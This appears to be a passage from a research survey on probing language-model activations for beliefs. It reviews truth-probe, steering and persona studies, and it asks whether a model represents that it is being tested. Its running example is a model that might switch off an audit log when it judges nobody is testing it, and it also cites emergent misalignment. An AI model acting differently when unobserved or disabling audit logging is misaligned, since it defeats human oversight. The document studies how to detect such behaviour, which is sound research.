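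The evidence for coherent beliefs is weaker. The comparison used only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy. These were 52% of the layers in the larger models and 19% in the smaller ones, and choosing them required the labels that CCS is supposed to work without. In the larger models, the median contradiction index associated with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41. A probe that always gave 0.5 would get 0.50, and one that always gave 0.71 to the accepted side and 0.29 to the rejected side would get 0.41.

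Instruction-tuned models were more accurate and contradicted themselves less, which Sadiekh and colleagues interpret as a sign of a more coherent belief structure. But instruction tuning also teaches a model which statements about women or minorities are acceptable. A representation of what an assistant should agree with would produce the same result.

### The four criteria in single attention heads

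Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria on language models that generate text from left to right. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on the outputs of individual attention heads.

| Criterion | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes that separate true from false | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering along the probe directions | Reliable changes in later behavior |
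| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to models under minimal functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief if it plays just the core causal roles of one.

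The result on use is particularly valuable because high detection accuracy often doesn't predict how well a probe steers the model. The result on uniformity depends on diverse training data. A probe trained on many subjects can find one direction that works for all of them even if the model doesn't represent truth in a unified way, so testing it on subjects absent from training is more demanding.

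Coherence is the weakest part of the case for calling a measured representation a belief. If the score for a claim only loosely constrains the score for its negation, it's unclear which of the two the model believes. Models' behavior can be incoherent too. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that a wrong answer can't be mistaken for an inconsistent one. It finds that size alone doesn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased logical failures.

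For the accounting case, a researcher could combine probes on single heads with gradients. To predict how much a head contributes to the answer, they would take the inner product of the log-odds gradient at the head's output and the difference of means for tests. The best places to look for a belief about being tested are heads where this product is large and the probe accurately separates tests from non-tests.

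### Beliefs that change as a story unfolds

Most truth probes use isolated statements, but a belief about a conversation should change as evidence arrives. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, followed such changes while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short synthetic stories. After each sentence, they asked how well a concept such as sadness applied to the story so far, from 0 to 10. They took the average rating, weighted by the model's probability for each number:

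$$y = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{10} i\, p_i.$$

If the model gave 6 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, $y$ would be 0.7. In one story, sadness rose when the hero fell into a hole and found frightened creatures there, then dropped when he rescued them.

The researchers then trained linear probes on 2,500 stories to predict these ratings from activations for the story text alone. The model wasn't shown the question in these runs, so the question can't have supplied the concept. On held-out stories, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and for genres, and 0.11 for a set of arbitrary concepts. Whether these errors are small depends on how much the ratings vary. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented number), a probe with an error of 0.09 would explain 64% of the variance.

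Steering also changed the ratings. Adding the probe's weights at one layer had no lasting effect because later layers corrected for it. Adding them at seven layers worked, as did adding a difference-of-means vector at a single layer. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The closer two emotions were on a map built from the model's ratings, the more steering towards one tended to raise the other, with a correlation of 0.65.

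Bigelow and colleagues interpret the ratings as beliefs about concepts, in line with the Bayesian account of steering. The spillover fits that interpretation, since someone who comes to think a story is sad should also think it less happy. But a vector that made the model more sensitive to gloomy vocabulary would probably have the same effect. The study also concerns a property of the text itself, whereas whether a conversation is a test depends on facts outside it. A researcher could adapt the method by asking the model after each message how likely it is that the conversation is a test, and by including messages that should reverse the judgment, such as proof that the client's payments are real.

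### Other things the score could measure

A gradient probe starts from the probability of a word, so it may measure the model's expectation of that word rather than a belief. The two can be separated in a hidden Markov model, where belief has an exact definition. The process moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Two histories can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones, and a model that tracks only the next symbol doesn't need to distinguish them.

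*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from such processes and recovered the belief states with linear probes. Its controls include a model that represents only its next-token predictions. In cases where the belief state should add nothing to those predictions, the activations contained no extra information. Similarly, a researcher could take conversations in which the log-odds of "test" are equal and check whether the probe's score still predicts what the model later does with the audit log.

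Recovering a belief state with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that probes could read the belief in the first three layers, but replacing activations there didn't change the model's predictions as the belief would require. Even replacing the whole residual stream at the chosen position failed to do so. Later layers may have recovered the information from other positions.

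The score may also represent what someone in the text thinks. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) found attention heads from which linear probes could predict what a story's protagonist or an all-knowing observer believes. Probes on the best heads exceeded 75% accuracy across 100 random splits of the data. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports that three models each represent a character's belief and the actual facts in one shared set of directions. Replacing the content found for one with the content found for the other moved the answer 87 to 95% of the way toward matching the new content. A separate mechanism selected whose view the question was about.

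If the model stores "test" in the same way, detecting it doesn't tell the researcher who believes there is a test. To check this in the accounting case, the researcher could have the user write, "My colleague is convinced that you are being tested, but he is wrong." If the probe measures the model's own belief, its score should hardly rise.

A model playing a role can say things it does not represent as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models with historical personas on claims that are false today, including some the historical figure would have believed and some he or she would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through the "luminiferous aether" but denied that the Sun orbits the Earth. The researchers scored both kinds of claim with truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's data,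 and also challenged the models to defend the claims.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on a persona changed what it said but hardly raised the truth scores of the persona's false beliefs. When challenged, the model stayed in character as Darwin and largely withdrew its claim about the aether. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behavior in general. Models with emergent misalignment had substantially higher truth scores for some false and malicious claims, and they defended such claims about half the time. A more intensive form of character training produced results between these two.

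Fine-tuning can also change the direction a probe finds. In one comparison, the truth directions before and after the misalignment training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model and put all the scores on one scale, with 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. The original model's probe showed an equal or larger rise, so retraining the probe didn't cause it. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that truth probes may still track how likely or coherent a statement is.

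Finally, the model may give the answer it was trained to give. Developers could train an assistant to reply "No" whenever someone asks whether it is in a test, regardless of what it has recognized. A researcher can imitate this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on that reply alone. If the log-odds of "Yes" fall sharply but the score measured before the query and the model's treatment of the audit log stay the same, the score measures something other than the trained answer. The researcher would also need to check, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, that fine-tuning hadn't rotated the direction.

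### The case for and against calling it a belief

On a functional view, a belief is a state that responds to evidence, fits with other beliefs and guides action, so attributing beliefs to a model doesn't require claiming that it is conscious or thinks like a human. If a representation does all this across many topics, calling it a belief helps predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tested. We attribute beliefs to other people on similar grounds, without identifying the states in their brains.

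Herrmann and Levinstein answer the common objection that a language model only predicts the next token by distinguishing the goal of training from the way the network achieves it. Evolution favors reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many domains because doing so helped them reproduce. The results on attention heads and personas support the functional view. In the attention-head study, directions that separated true from false statements also steered the model's behavior. In the persona study, scores along the same kind of direction predicted which claims a persona model would defend.

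Someone with this view should change their mind if the score changed but the model's actions did not. Suppose that credible proof of a live system lowers the "test" score and changes the model's answer to "No", but the model still handles the log, permissions and its own mistakes exactly as it does in tests. If this happened across many scenarios, the representation would explain the model's answers about tests but not its actions in them.

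Critics can explain a probe's results without assuming that the model has a belief about its situation. A concept gradient is, by definition, the direction that makes a word more likely, so its effects on other behavior may come from a general readiness to talk about tests, which then influences what the model writes next. The score may also reflect the text itself, since probes for evaluation awareness have repeatedly responded to format, and truth probes to words that often occur together.

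Pairs of messages with the same words but opposite implications would help test whether surface features of the text explain the score. For example, a classifier that counts words can't distinguish "The staging server is down, so use the live one" from "The live server is down, so use the staging one." If the score were consistently higher for the second message, and the model treated the log accordingly, that explanation would be much less plausible.

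That result might not rule out the explanation based on readiness to speak. To test this explanation, the researcher could make the model act without writing any reasoning, steer it with the "test" vector, and clamp the later J-lens coordinates for "test" and its synonyms to their original values. If the steering still changed what the model did with the log, its effect could not depend entirely on the model becoming readier to say those words. If the effect disappeared, the result would be inconclusive, because the clamp might have removed the concept along with the word.

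A weaker notion of belief may fit some of the evidence better. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes and say which attribute mattered most. The models' choices were systematic, but the reasons they gave only partly matched the pattern in those choices. Similarly, a model's decisions could depend on whether a conversation looks like a test, even if its answer to "Is this a test?" doesn't reliably reflect that.

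Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for mapping activations onto beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretability should start from behavior rather than internal representations. The changes in sign and direction under a new prompt framing give this argument some support. The best evidence against it would be a score that predicts behavior better than the model's past behavior does. For example, two models might treat the audit log identically in every earlier test, and the score might correctly identify which one will switch the log off when it has good evidence that nobody is testing it.
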